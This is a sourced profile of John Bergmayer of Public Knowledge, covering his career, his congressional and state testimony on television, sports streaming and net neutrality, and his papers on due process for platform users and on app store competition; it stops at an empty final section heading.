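# John Bergmayer, Legal Director of Public Knowledge: Career and Policy Work

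## Education, hiring and rise to legal director

John Bergmayer is an American technology lawyer and the legal director of Public Knowledge, a nonprofit in Washington, DC that advocates on internet, communications and copyright policy. He joined the group soon after law school and has stayed. He first worked there on cable boxes and broadband, and later on subjects including online platforms, copyright and generative AI (software that produces text, images, sound or video on request). His work is of interest mainly because Americans are arguing about AI largely through laws that predate it, and he had spent years on several of those laws before chatbots became a legal problem.

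### Public Knowledge

David Bollier, a writer and activist, and Gigi Sohn founded Public Knowledge in 2001, according to InfluenceWatch, a conservative watchdog site that is critical of the group. *Gigi B. Sohn* (2019), a short biography from the U.S. House of Representatives, lists her as chief executive from 2001 to 2013. She then became counselor to the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, broadcast, cable and satellite services in the US. InfluenceWatch calls Public Knowledge "left-progressive," and the news site Axios, which is not a critic of the group, has also called it a leading progressive voice.

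Public Knowledge is a small organization. According to InfluenceWatch, which draws on the group's tax return for 2018, it had 20 employees, spent about $2.9 million and took in about $2.2 million. It spent only $29,916 on lobbying, roughly 1 percent of its spending. That figure understates how much persuading the staff do, because US tax law counts attempts to influence legislation as lobbying but excludes most argument before agencies and courts, where the group does much of its work. Its lawyers testify before legislatures, file comments with the FCC, write policy papers and submit amicus briefs, which are written arguments given to a court by someone who is not a party to the case.

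Net neutrality and Section 230 come up constantly in this work. Net neutrality is the rule that an internet provider may not block, slow or favor particular lawful traffic. In *Written Testimony of John Bergmayer*, Bergmayer (2020) described it to a committee of the Maryland House of Delegates as extending to broadband the old principle of common carriage, the duty of a network such as the telephone system to serve all comers. InfluenceWatch defines net neutrality as a ban on charging different rates for different packets of data, and omits the blocking and degrading of services, which Bergmayer put first. Section 230, a US law of 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a libel, the victim can generally sue the user but not the site.

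Foundations have paid for most of this. The MacArthur Foundation's *Public Knowledge* grant page lists three awards between 2002 and 2007, totaling $1.925 million. The earliest was for policy work on intellectual property and research on its economics. The Ford Foundation's *Public Knowledge* page lists another $600,000 in general support for January 2009 to June 2010, about when Bergmayer arrived. Public Knowledge says that foundations still provide most of its revenue, that some supporters disagree with its positions, and that it caps each corporation's contributions at 10 percent of its annual budget.

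In 2024 Google, Meta, Microsoft, Netflix and OpenAI each gave Public Knowledge at least $100,000. AT&T and T-Mobile each gave at least $50,000, the cable company Charter gave at least $25,000, and Verizon is listed in the $10,000 band. Public Knowledge therefore gets some of its funding from companies with a direct stake in subjects Bergmayer writes about, including broadband rules, platform regulation and AI. The cap on donations applies to each company, not to an industry's total. Public Knowledge has still called for aggressive antitrust enforcement against Google, Facebook and Amazon, and it publicly opposed AT&T's purchase of Time Warner. The donations have not stopped it from opposing its donors, but a donor list can't show whether they ever soften its arguments.

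### Law school and a summer in Washington

Bergmayer earned a degree in English at Colorado State University. According to the *John Bergmayer* page on CircleID, a website on internet infrastructure and policy, he spent six years in the Colorado Army National Guard and worked various jobs around the state before enrolling at the University of Colorado Law School. He joined CircleID as a contributor in June 2007, while still a student. His post there was about companies that sell mobile service over another carrier's network. He thought their success, though imperfect, showed that something like open access could work in wireless, with carriers selling capacity wholesale and other firms competing for the customers.

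He spent that summer as a law clerk at Public Knowledge. Silicon Flatirons, a technology policy center at the University of Colorado, helped make this possible through its *Hatfield Scholars Program*, established in 2006, which gives students grants for summer internships in government or the public interest. Bergmayer's account of the summer, written for the center, is the most informative document on his early career because it describes his tasks and not just his posts. The biggest issue in the office was the coming auction of radio frequencies in the 700 MHz band. He researched it, wrote quick memos, blog posts and handouts, and sat in on meetings with congressional staff and FCC commissioners. Most of his account, however, concerns two filings.

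One was a letter to the FCC about cable boxes. Section 629 of the Communications Act requires the FCC to ensure that consumers can buy equipment for watching cable television from companies unconnected to the cable operator. Public Knowledge has compared the situation to the days when AT&T barred customers from attaching their own telephones to its network, so most people leased one and paid far more than it was worth. The FCC's remedy relied on the CableCARD, a security device that goes into a television or box from an ordinary shop and unlocks the channels the customer has paid for. By 2007 the argument had moved on to services such as video on demand, which require the box to send signals back to the cable company. The consumer electronics and cable industries had competing plans for this, and Bergmayer's letter largely backed the electronics makers. He then had to defend it in a meeting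 with cable industry lawyers, who were, he wrote, "quite piqued" that the group had gotten involved in such a technical area.

Bergmayer thought the letter had "apparently" worked, since the FCC went on to open a formal proceeding on the electronics industry's proposal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, hosts comments from that proceeding that appear to be the follow-up filing he said he had prepared. According to the comments, the FCC sought public comment on the cable industry's competing plan at the same time, so the letter may not have prompted the proceeding. The comments favor the electronics industry's plan as more likely to bring competition, lower prices and better products, and they argue that viewers should not need the cable industry's proprietary software to get basic programming.

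The other filing was a reply to NBC Universal, which had asked the FCC to make internet providers block applications that allow copyright infringement. Bergmayer drafted it for Public Knowledge and about a dozen other groups. The groups argued that the FCC had no jurisdiction to impose such a duty, and that even if it did, network filters would be bad policy and would fail technically. Thirteen years later, in Maryland, he criticized the FCC for deciding that it lacked basic authority over broadband providers. The two positions are compatible, since a regulator may have power to stop a network from blocking traffic but not to order it to block some. But they show that his view of the FCC's authority depends on how the agency intends to use it.

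Bergmayer had to change both filings substantially, or "calibrate the message" as he put it, before allied groups would sign on. The documents he drafted at Public Knowledge were negotiated from the start, so they are a safer guide to what the coalition could agree on than to what he privately thought.

### From staff attorney to legal director

Public Knowledge announced Bergmayer's hiring in a short statement from Sohn. She said he had received his law degree from Colorado "earlier this year," with a specialty in telecommunications and high-technology law, and called him one of the finest summer clerks the group had had. As a staff attorney, he would continue the work he had done as a clerk on consumer set-top boxes and broadband policy. Set-top boxes remained an active policy issue, and in 2010 the FCC adopted its *Third Report and Order* to fix what it admitted were shortcomings in its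 CableCARD rules.

The notice is undated, but the most likely year is 2009. Bergmayer had started law school by June 2007, so he would have graduated by 2009 if he took the usual three years. When Public Knowledge promoted him in July 2019, it credited him with nine years of service. Nine completed years would put his start between July 2009 and July 2010, and only 2009 fits both facts. This is an inference, because "nine years" could be rounded and some students take longer than three years to finish law school.

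Other organizations' event pages list his next title as senior staff attorney. The *John Bergmayer* page of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, lists him with that title alongside a panel of September 27, 2013 on replacing the old telephone network with internet-based systems. The Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian lawyers' group, uses the same title on its page for a podcast about a federal appeals court's net neutrality ruling of January 14, 2014. He appeared on the podcast opposite Randolph May, president of a free-market think tank.

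InfluenceWatch identifies him as senior counsel in its account of the February 2019 appeals court decision that let AT&T keep Time Warner, a result he called disappointing but not surprising. If these pages show the titles he held at the time, he became senior staff attorney before autumn 2013 and senior counsel between early 2014 and early 2019.

Bergmayer's promotion to legal director is much better documented. Axios' *Chris Lewis named CEO of Public Knowledge in D.C* (2019) dates it to July 15, 2019, as part of a leadership change. Gene Kimmelman, a former chief counsel in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, was stepping aside as chief executive, and Chris Lewis, the group's chief lobbyist, was taking over. Public Knowledge announced that Bergmayer would lead its work before the courts and supervise legal and policy analysis on every issue, "with a special focus on intermediary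 liability and copyright." Intermediary liability concerns when a service is legally responsible for what its users do, which in the United States is mostly a matter of Section 230. Bergmayer's colleague Phillip Berenbroick became policy director, in charge of the group's advocacy and of advising policymakers in Congress and at the agencies.

The division of labor was apparently never strict, since Bergmayer appeared before the Maryland committee the following February, as legal director, to support a state bill. Public Knowledge had hired him to work on set-top boxes and broadband, but in 2019 it gave him particular responsibility for platform liability and copyright. Those turned out to be two of the fields in which generative AI caused the most legal trouble.

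Several people led Public Knowledge's legal work before Bergmayer, under various titles. Mike Godwin was legal director for a time, according to Radio World's *Public Knowledge Promotes Two*. Harold Feld, who came from the Media Access Project, another media advocacy group, also held the post, which Eggerton's *Harold Feld Named Legal Director For Public Knowledge* described as lead attorney before the FCC and in the courts. When Feld became senior vice president, his deputy Sherwin Siy took over the legal team as vice president for legal affairs, according to Next TV's *Public Knowledge Elevates Feld to SVP*. Public Knowledge later hired Ryan Clough, a litigator and former congressional staffer, as general counsel to direct the team.

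Bergmayer became legal director in 2019. Public Knowledge had changed what the job involved several times to suit whoever held it. Feld never left the organization. Its *Our Team* page for 2026 still lists him as senior vice president and Bergmayer as legal director, on a staff of eighteen. The page also lists "Trustworthy AI" among the organization's issues, alongside older ones such as net neutrality, copyright reform and spectrum policy.

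### Bar memberships and the standard biography

Sources differ on where Bergmayer is licensed to practice law. The ITIF page lists him as a member of the District of Columbia and Colorado bars. The Federalist Society biography, which accompanies a later event, mentions only Colorado, so his joining the DC bar between the two events would not explain the difference. One of the biographies may be out of date, but only the bars' own registers could confirm his status at either date. Public Knowledge's current staff biography omits his bar memberships, his degree and all dates.

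That staff biography is the description of Bergmayer most people will see first. In two sentences, it describes him as specializing in telecommunications, media, internet and intellectual property issues, and as working to give everyone from ordinary citizens to artists and technological innovators a say in digital policy. Nearly the same wording appears on the ITIF and Federalist Society pages, in the 2019 promotion notice, and on the International Institute of Communications (IIC) speaker page, *John Bergmayer*. The Federalist Society notes that speakers provide their own biographies in most cases and that it does not edit them.

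The half a dozen pages that agree with one another are therefore closer to one source than to six, because their information comes from Bergmayer or his employer. They are good enough evidence of his job title and specialties, which neither would have much reason to get wrong, but very little evidence of his standing. Lewis's remark in the promotion notice that Bergmayer "is respected in the broader community for his intelligence and policy acumen" may well be true, but it is also weak evidence, since a chief executive can be expected to praise someone he has just promoted.

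The standard text is also outdated. Most of its wording was in place by 2013, and it was still in use when Bergmayer spoke at a 2025 symposium on AI. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *John Bergmayer* page described him to that audience as a specialist in telecommunications, the internet and intellectual property, and did not mention AI.

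## Testimony on broadband, television and sports streaming

Bergmayer testified to Congress about television at least four times between 2013 and 2025, and to legislators in Maryland and Vermont about broadband. In each prepared statement he names the laws he wants changed, so the statements are a good record of what he argues for. They are poor evidence of his influence, because hearing records don't show why legislators later voted as they did.

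### Cable's bottleneck

On May 14, 2013, Bergmayer testified at "The State of Video," a Senate Commerce subcommittee hearing on whether laws written for broadcast and cable still suited a market that included Netflix. In *Testimony of John Bergmayer*, Bergmayer (2013) argued that Congress should help online video become a real competitor before lifting the rules that restrained cable and satellite companies, because lifting them too early would leave those companies in control of a bottleneck.

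Subscription television used to need its own specialized network, and the market could support only a few. Network owners decided which channels reached viewers. According to Bergmayer, cable operators used this power after 1984 to demand ownership stakes from young channels such as CNN and Discovery, and to sign exclusive deals that kept channels like MTV off satellite. Satellite companies could not attract customers without popular channels, so cable operators had little competition to hold down their prices. Congress responded in 1992 with program access rules, which gave competitors a right to channels that cable operators owned, and program carriage rules, which barred operators from demanding a stake in a channel in return for carrying it.

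Bergmayer argued that the internet had removed the need for a separate network but left the bottleneck in place. Most people bought broadband from a company that also sold them television. That company controlled the line that Netflix had to use, and it could keep popular shows off the internet because it owned them or because its contracts limited online distribution. His most concrete evidence concerned data caps, or monthly limits on broadband use. Comcast had estimated that a household replacing its cable package with online video would need 288 gigabytes a month, and had set its cap at 250. He acknowledged in a footnote that Comcast had since raised the cap, so the example shows the effect a cap could have rather than the effect of Comcast's cap in 2013.

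Bergmayer wanted Congress to repeal several rules that protected broadcasters. One was the sports blackout rule. Next TV explained that it stopped cable and satellite companies from showing a game that was blacked out on broadcast television, for instance because an NFL team had not sold out its stadium. Another rule made every cable subscriber pay for broadcast channels that were free over the air. He wanted to keep the program access and carriage rules and extend them to any online service that chose to be regulated like a cable company. He was more cautious about retransmission consent, which requires cable and satellite companies to get a station's permission, usually for a fee, to carry its signal. He thought the system was dysfunctional but too closely tied to copyright law to scrap quickly.

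Some of the testimony came from FCC filings, including a letter of January 22, 2013, in which Bergmayer complained that supposedly competing stations were negotiating their retransmission fees together, raising the fees and ultimately viewers' bills. In the testimony he also defended the CableCARD, the subject of his early work at Public Knowledge. Charter, a cable company, had asked the FCC to waive some rules. Bergmayer argued that the agency's Media Bureau had gone far beyond this request and misapplied a recent court decision to eliminate most CableCARD requirements.

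Industry witnesses at the hearing were more positive. Smith (2013), in *Statement of the Honorable Gordon Smith*, called the state of broadcast video "very bright" on behalf of the broadcasters, and Powell (2013), in *Testimony of Michael K. Powell*, credited cable with driving innovation from its beginning. Bergmayer objected to the price of television but did not dispute its quality. Cable had reached $86 a month in 2011, and one market research firm expected it to reach $200 by 2020. Netflix cost less than $10. Twelve years after the hearing, he told the Senate that YouTube TV, an online bundle of channels, cost about $85 a month, which is still expensive, though less than the 2011 cable price after adjusting for inflation.

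Congress never adopted his program as a whole. The FCC repealed the sports blackout rule in September 2014. It also considered treating online services like cable companies, but never issued a final rule.

In the same testimony, Bergmayer defended Aereo, which rented customers remote antennas and sent them their local broadcast channels over the internet without paying the stations. He argued that the service was legal under copyright law, citing a federal appeals court ruling from six weeks earlier, and that it gave people only the free local signals they were already entitled to watch. The Supreme Court disagreed in June 2014, holding in *ABC v. Aereo* that Aereo was publicly performing the broadcasters' programs, much as a cable system does. Aereo suspended its service within days.

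### Renewing the satellite television law

On March 26, 2014, Bergmayer testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the Satellite Television Extension and Localism Act (STELA), parts of which were due to expire that December. The Judiciary and Commerce Committees both handled the law because, as Public Knowledge explained, it involved copyright and communications law.

In *Testimony of John Bergmayer* (2014), Bergmayer urged Congress to renew STELA permanently and stop creating "artificial crises every few years." He described it as the law that let satellite companies keep carrying local stations. The Congressional Research Service (2014) described a narrower effect, saying that about 1.5 million satellite households would probably lose network stations from outside their own area if the law lapsed.

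He also wanted the FCC to be able to order arbitration when a station and a satellite or cable company could not agree on a fee, and to keep the station available to subscribers in the meantime. He wanted the agency to be able to redraw television markets for satellite, as it already could for cable, to help viewers in "orphan counties" whose assigned market did not provide relevant local programming. He opposed a House proposal to repeal the "integration ban," which required cable companies to use separate security hardware in the boxes they leased, as store-bought boxes had to. The ban gave the companies a reason to make the CableCARD work.

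The House passed a five-year renewal on July 22, 2014, and a version of it became law in December. The law included the redrawing of satellite markets that Bergmayer had sought, and it restricted joint fee negotiations by stations, which he had complained about in his 2013 letter. But it left out permanence and the arbitration power, which he had also sought, and it repealed the integration ban. The parts he won are weak evidence of his influence, because cable and satellite companies, which pay the fees, had also pushed to restrict joint negotiation. Congress made a narrower satellite license permanent in 2019.

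### Sports on streaming services

By 2024 much popular programming was online, and viewers now had trouble working out which service had it. Bergmayer testified about this to a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee on January 31, 2024, and to the Senate Commerce Committee on May 6, 2025. In *Testimony of John Bergmayer* (2024), he described games moving from free broadcast television to paid services, such as a recent playoff game between Kansas City and Miami that most of the country could watch only on Peacock. *Testimony of John Bergmayer* (2025) reuses much of that statement and adds a league-by-league account of exclusive deals and blackouts.

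Baseball is his most detailed example. Each club owns the right to show most of its games in its home territory, and has usually sold that right exclusively to a regional sports network, a channel that carries local teams. The league sells a smaller set of games nationally, in separate packages, to companies including Fox, ESPN, TBS and Apple. It sells the remaining games to out-of-town fans through its own service, MLB.tv. Because the local and national buyers have paid for exclusivity, MLB.tv has to black out the games those buyers carry. One team's season is therefore split among several services, and which ones a fan needs depends on where the fan lives.

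Bergmayer gave the Senate three prices: $150 a season for MLB.tv, $10 a month for Apple TV+ and about $85 a month for YouTube TV or a similar service. Over a six-month regular season, an out-of-town fan would pay $150, $60 and about $510, for a total of about $720. MLB.tv supplies most of the games for $150. The other $570 is for national games, which according to the league are fewer than 10 percent of the regular season. A few exclusive games can therefore cost more than all the rest, though the total overstates the cost of baseball a little, since YouTube TV carries far more than sports and many households would buy it anyway.

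MLB.tv blacks out a fan's local team, and a general bundle may not include the regional network that shows its games. In Washington, YouTube TV did not carry the channel that showed the Nationals. In Denver, Comcast did not carry the local sports network from late 2019 to October 2023, so most of its customers could not watch the Avalanche or the Nuggets at home during their championship seasons.

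Bergmayer blamed regulation for part of this. The program access rules of 1992 covered channels delivered by satellite, so Comcast delivered its Philadelphia sports network over land lines and could withhold it from competitors. He also said that regional sports networks emerged to evade those rules. That can't be the full explanation, because such networks already existed in the 1980s.

Executives from three leagues replied at the Senate hearing. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Field of Streams* (2025) includes their testimony with his. Kenny Gersh of Major League Baseball said that 29 of the 30 clubs now sold streaming subscriptions directly to local fans, at about $20 a month, "virtually eliminating" local blackouts. William Koenig of the National Basketball Association said that the league had limited itself to three national partners to avoid splitting its games further, and would put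 75 regular-season games a year on free networks, up from 15. David Proper of the National Hockey League defended the Sports Broadcasting Act, the 1961 law that lets teams sell television rights jointly without violating antitrust law. He said that if every team sold its own national rights, a fan who wanted all the games would have to buy even more packages.

Proper's point is awkward for Bergmayer. In written answers after the hearing, Bergmayer said that joint selling had led to less experimentation, but he also wanted a "one-stop shop" for out-of-town fans, which is very hard to build unless somebody controls all the rights. He did not ask Congress to end the exemption, and told Senator Maria Cantwell that some coordination made sense but that the leagues should give the public something in return. His position on out-of-town fans was close to the leagues'. Gersh said baseball hoped to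 offer a single home for games not shown nationally once its main contracts ended after the 2028 season.

They disagreed about free local games. Bergmayer argued that taxpayers subsidize stadiums and Congress grants the leagues antitrust protection, so teams that take public money should have to show their games free in their home market, on broadcast television or an ad-supported stream. He also thought teams should have to tell fans in advance where to watch each game. He supported the Stop Sports Blackouts Act, which would require refunds when a dispute removes a channel that customers have paid for, and the older FANS Act, which would have made the antitrust exemption conditional on limits to blackouts.

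Bergmayer called free, ad-supported local games "a viable business model" but gave no figures. Gersh told Senator Eric Schmitt in writing that over-the-air games often bring in less than they cost to produce. Gersh has an obvious interest in saying so, but his claim was specific. The best evidence for Bergmayer's side came from Proper of the hockey league, who said that the Vegas Golden Knights' ratings rose 700 percent in the first year after they moved to free local television. He did not say what the club earned. If Gersh is right, somebody has to cover the losses on free games, and Bergmayer's proposal becomes an argument about how much the public should get in return for a stadium subsidy.

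Neither hearing was about a particular bill, so neither led directly to a vote. Senator Ted Cruz, the chairman in 2025, warned against putting cable-era regulation on streaming services. Senator Bernie Moreno told the leagues that fixing the problem themselves would hurt less than having Congress do it. Two other senators discussed public broadcasting with Bergmayer, at a time when the Trump administration was trying to defund it. He said closing stations would create "news deserts," especially in rural areas. Congress canceled the funding that July.

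### Net neutrality in the states

Bergmayer told the Senate that streaming had lowered a major barrier to competition, as long as broadband companies stayed open to every service. He had already spent several years asking states to guarantee that openness because the FCC had stopped doing so.

Bergmayer argues that a federal agency can preempt, or override, state law only where Congress has given it authority. The FCC has broad powers over common carriers, such as telephone companies, under Title II of the Communications Act, and much weaker powers over "information services." In 2018 it moved broadband into the weaker category, repealed its own net neutrality rules and declared that states could not write replacements. Bergmayer contends that if the FCC has no authority over broadband, it cannot stop states from regulating it. He told Vermont legislators that the FCC's deregulation "also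 removed the ability of the FCC to preempt state regulation."

The federal appeals court in Washington, DC had accepted most of this in *Mozilla v. FCC* in October 2019. It upheld the FCC's deregulation but struck down the blanket ban on state rules, for essentially the reason Bergmayer gives. It left open whether a particular state law might be invalid because it conflicts with the FCC's order.

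Bergmayer relied on that decision in Maryland on February 26, 2020, when he asked the House Economic Matters Committee to support HB 957, a state net neutrality bill. He wrote that the court had "opened the door" to the states, which could also use their authority to police practices such as unfair billing or the sale of customers' data. Based on the same ruling, opponents of state rules expected laws like this one to fail case by case, and they advised Maryland to await the outcome of lawsuits against California and Vermont. That advice was reasonable at the time, since it was still unclear whether such laws would survive. The legislature ended its session because of the pandemic three weeks after Bergmayer's testimony, and HB 957 did not become law.

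Later rulings mostly supported Bergmayer's position. In 2022 a federal appeals court refused to block California's net neutrality law. In 2024 another upheld a New York law requiring low-cost broadband plans for poorer households, reversing a trial judge who had blocked it. Bergmayer told Vermont in 2025 that courts had "consistently" backed the states, which was true of the appeals courts but not of the New York trial judge.

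In January 2025, the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, struck down the FCC's attempt to restore national net neutrality rules. Bergmayer presented this as a gap for states to fill. The ruling probably helps his argument more than he acknowledged. He had described the FCC's lack of authority as a choice made by the first Trump administration, which would mean a later FCC could reverse it. The Sixth Circuit, however, held that the Communications Act itself puts broadband in the more lightly regulated category, and the FCC cannot change that on its own. Congress still could, and it could also override state rules directly.

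From October 1, 2025, the Vermont Legislature's *H.11* (2025) would have barred companies from selling broadband without a state certificate of net neutrality compliance. Vermont already required such compliance from companies that wanted state contracts. The bill also covered advertised speeds, fees, data caps, complaints and service during emergencies.

In his written *Testimony of John Bergmayer* (2025), presented to a House committee on March 18, Bergmayer strongly supported the bill but thought the certificate was a mistake because it might shift attention from how a company treats traffic to whether its paperwork was in order. He preferred a direct rule. He also proposed that advertised prices include any charge a customer cannot avoid. A company could charge separately for a Wi-Fi router that customers may replace with their own, but not for the terminal that connects a house to a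 fiber network.

Bergmayer approved of Vermont's existing contract requirement and claimed that even a new federal broadband law could not stop the state from using its purchasing power this way. That claim is too strong. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law restricting state purchases from companies that did business with Burma, because it conflicted with a federal statute. States have more freedom as customers than as regulators, but Congress can limit that freedom too.

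The wireless industry opposed H.11. Reed (2025) told the committee in *Testimony of Annissa Reed* that the bill would impose unnecessary burdens. Hartnett reported in *Lawmakers look for more time on broadband bills* that the industry's trade group pointed to an 11 percent fall in wireless prices since 2017. The doubts of state officials may have mattered more. The Department of Public Service did not oppose the bill but said it already resolved complaints through its relationships with providers. The attorney general's office thought the department was better placed to regulate. In his testimony a month later, Bergmayer still gave the attorney general most of the work, including writing rules on fees and monitoring competition, and did not address that reluctance.

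Bergmayer also testified late, four days after March 14, the date by which most bills had to leave committee to advance that year. The committee's chair had already said it would not vote before that date. The Vermont Legislature's *An act relating to consumer protections applicable to broadband and VoIP services* (2025), the bill's official history, lists no vote and shows H.11 in the same House committee, which last took it up on January 7, 2026.

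## Policy papers on online platforms and app stores

Bergmayer wrote two long papers for Public Knowledge on what a company owes to people who cannot easily do without it. He chose this subject himself, whereas committees choose the subject of congressional testimony. He is the sole author of both papers, so they show his reasoning more fully than the filings he negotiated with allied groups.

### Due process for users

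In *Even Under Kind Masters*, Bergmayer (2018) argued that dominant online platforms should have to give users due process when punishing them. Due process is the legal principle that nobody should suffer a serious loss without learning the reason and getting a fair chance to answer. He would apply it when a platform suspends an account, removes a post or listing, or stops sharing revenue with a user. The title comes from Woodrow Wilson, who did not want to depend on the goodwill of powerful companies even if they behaved well.

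Platforms with billions of users inevitably make mistakes, and a dominant one has little incentive to fix them because its users have nowhere else to go. Someone in a rural area may depend on Amazon for goods that no local shop sells, and a video maker may earn a living on YouTube. Bergmayer expected public pressure over harassment and other harmful content to produce more mistakes, as platforms turned to easily fooled algorithms and undertrained contractors. He admitted that he did not know how large the problem was. Platforms' published figures on removals did not show how often the removals were mistaken, so he relied mostly on press stories.

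The US Constitution guarantees due process only against the government. Some legal scholars consider that limit incoherent, since private companies rely on state law and on courts that enforce their contracts. Bergmayer found this view appealing but impractical, partly because few people would want the Constitution to make Facebook carry hate speech and pornography. He preferred to use constitutional due process as a model and impose similar requirements on companies by other means. Governments already regulated private businesses that the public depended on, such as railroads and telephone companies. He also thought private decisions could do more harm than government ones, as when an insurer's refusal to pay for a medical procedure hurts someone far more than a town's refusal to issue a picnic permit.

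### Deciding which platforms are dominant

Bergmayer based his definition of dominance on a 1980 order in which the FCC divided telephone carriers into dominant and non-dominant and planned different rules for each. A dominant carrier was one with market power, which the FCC assessed by looking at the number and size of competitors, the barriers to entry and the availability of substitutes. It paid particular attention to control of a "bottleneck," a facility that newcomers must be allowed to share or they will fail. Bergmayer suggested that a platform's bottleneck might be an app store or access to data.

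He added social and political importance to the definition of dominance, so Twitter could count as dominant because of its role in political debate and in certain professions, even if its market power alone would not qualify it. This makes the definition much broader. It is also less predictable, since a company can estimate its market share but can't easily tell how a tribunal will rate its political importance.

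Bergmayer did not want users to have to win an antitrust-style argument about market power before they could complain. He also doubted that a fixed threshold would work, because companies could arrange to stay just below it. Under his compromise, a user would bring a complaint, the platform could argue that it was not dominant, and an impartial decision-maker would rule. Later users could rely on that ruling unless circumstances changed. This would work well for everyone except the first complainant, who would still have to go through much of the argument about market power that Bergmayer wanted to spare users.

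### How an appeal would work

Bergmayer took his list of procedures from a 1975 article by Henry Friendly, a federal appeals judge. The procedures would apply, for example, if Amazon closed a seller's account because it believed her phone chargers were counterfeit.

Amazon would have to tell the seller which chargers it meant and how they broke a published rule. A form letter or a link to its policies would not be enough. Amazon could suspend her immediately if the chargers were a danger to buyers, but for a technical violation that hurt nobody, it should probably warn her first. She could appeal for free, alone or with a representative, to someone who did not work for Amazon or depend on it for business. That requirement would rule out most company-paid arbitration.

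At the appeal she could produce invoices, call her supplier as a witness, see Amazon's evidence and question the people whose judgment or testimony it relied on. If software had flagged her, a human would have to make or confirm the decision. Amazon would have to drop the charge if it could not justify the software's conclusion in her case. The tribunal would decide only on the evidence presented and explain its decision in writing. It could restore her account or choose a milder penalty, such as removing the chargers and leaving her other listings up. Other sellers could cite the decision in their own cases.

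This is close to a small trial. Bergmayer doubted that a platform's internal appeals could be impartial and leaned toward having a public body with independent funding run it, but he did not settle the question or call for specific legislation.

### Cost, spam and platforms' speech rights

Bergmayer answered the objection about cost by arguing that platforms would not need to hold a full hearing each time they took down spam. They would only need to give users who felt wronged a way to be heard, which he said dominant platforms could afford. This addresses the cost of hearings better than the cost of notices, because platforms would owe a specific explanation to every user whose post or account they removed, whether or not the user appealed. He did not estimate either cost.

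Spammers could also exploit the system, using precise explanations to learn what to change next time and free appeals to waste the tribunal's time. The 2018 paper has little on this beyond Friendly's remark that some losses are too small to justify any hearing. Two years later Bergmayer added that platforms would need safeguards against abuse and ways to dispose of trivial disputes, but he did not explain how a platform could give honest users specific explanations without helping spammers evade its rules.

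He addressed platforms' right to free speech only indirectly. His proposal would let platforms write their own content rules but regulate how they applied them. He also cited Supreme Court cases allowing the law to limit broadcasters' and shopping mall owners' control over speech on their property. Later litigation showed that procedural rules can also raise free speech problems. In 2022, one federal appeals court blocked a Florida requirement that platforms justify each removal in detail, because the burden could chill the platforms' speech, while another upheld notice and appeal rules in Texas. The Supreme Court sent both cases back in 2024 without settling the matter.

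Bergmayer disputed the claim that regulation protects incumbents by raising costs for newcomers. He argued that newcomers would not bear these costs because they are not dominant. He did not see due process as a substitute for breaking companies up, and he also wanted stricter merger review, technical standards that help competing services work together, and vigorous antitrust enforcement.

### Apple and Google as gatekeepers

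In *Tending the Garden*, Bergmayer (2020) examined Apple's and Google's app stores. Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization founded by eBay's founder and his wife, supported the research. Bergmayer thought the app stores had probably done more good than harm, because many people had previously been afraid to install software at all.

Bergmayer was concerned that Apple and Google each controlled both an operating system and the main app store for it, while making apps that competed with others sold there. In 2020 the App Store was the only practical way for most people to install software on an iPhone. Android allowed "sideloading," or installing apps from outside the official store, but this was awkward enough that most developers still needed Google's store. Both companies generally took about 30 percent of the price of paid apps.

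Control of the operating system gave platform owners' own apps further advantages. Apple collected location data from iPhones by default to improve Apple Maps, even from people who used a competitor such as Waze, while other developers had to ask for permission. Apple also tolerated parental control apps that relied on a tool meant for managing company phones, then cracked down on them after releasing a similar feature of its own. Bergmayer acknowledged that Apple had a real security reason, since the tool gave outsiders access to very sensitive data, and noted that Apple gave its own feature away for free. He thought the same policy could both protect privacy and harm competition.

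In his view, competition between Apple and Google does not solve this, partly because an iPhone owner who moves to Android needs a new phone and loses iMessage and purchased apps. His stronger argument is that even if users could switch instantly, developers would "have no choice but to meet users where they are." A developer who leaves the App Store can't reach iPhone owners by selling on Android, and few people would change phones because Apple charges developers too much.

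The size of the commission is weaker evidence of abuse. Bergmayer pointed out that Steam, a store for PC games, also took 30 percent, although developers could sell their games elsewhere. He wanted to limit which sales Apple and Google could take a share of and to give developers a way around the stores, but he did not propose capping the commission.

### What he would change

Bergmayer would let a store require its own payment system only for features that a developer could have included in a single up-front purchase, such as the full version of a photo editor. The requirement would not cover ebooks, subscriptions, cloud storage or items in games. At a 30 percent commission, Apple would take $3 from the sale of a $10 ebook that it neither wrote nor published. Amazon avoided the commission by not selling books in its Kindle iPhone app, a result he thought helped nobody. He would also let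 developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere.

To put competitors on more equal terms, he would let users replace default apps, stop platforms from preinstalling their own subscription services, and make them publish how they rank search results. He also argued that platforms should not use private data about other companies' apps to design their own, and should give outside developers secure access to major new features. He would still let platforms add features that outsiders had thought of first, because a built-in flashlight, for example, makes a phone better even though it may ruin the makers of flashlight apps.

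Some of his recommendations had little to do with competition. He wanted platforms to release technical information about obsolete systems so that archivists could keep old software running, and to let users transfer and merge their accounts so that parents could leave apps and ebooks to their children. He also wanted stores to offer free trials and discounted upgrades, and to give developers due process when rejecting their apps.

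The most contentious proposal was sideloading. In 2022, Apple's head of government affairs, Tim Powderly, warned the Senate that sideloaded apps would skip Apple's privacy and security checks, allowing malware and scams to spread, according to MacRumors' *U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee Approves Another Antitrust Bill That Would Allow Sideloading* (2022).

Bergmayer proposed allowing sideloading only with code signing. A developer uses a secret key to attach a digital signature to an app, and the phone checks the signature against a matching public key. If anyone has altered the app, the check fails. If the app turns out to be harmful, the platform can revoke its certificate and stop it from launching. To keep Apple from using this system to block apps it simply disliked, he wanted several organizations to issue certificates, perhaps including the nonprofit Mozilla.

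A signature shows who made an app and that nobody has changed it, but not that the app is safe. Bergmayer conceded that signing, even with malware scans and tighter limits on what apps can do, would probably not match the security of app store review. For example, his paper describes how Facebook and Google misused certificates meant for internal company software to distribute apps that closely monitored users. Signing did not prevent this, but it let Apple shut the apps down.

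Having several authorities also creates risks. Many organizations issue certificates for websites, and in 2011 hackers broke into one, the Dutch company DigiNotar, and created fake certificates for Google's sites. Apple could refuse to recognize careless authorities, but then it would keep much of the power that Bergmayer wanted to spread. His proposal is a reasonable compromise for people who accept some extra risk in exchange for choice, but it does not show that the risk is small.

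### Later bills and court rulings

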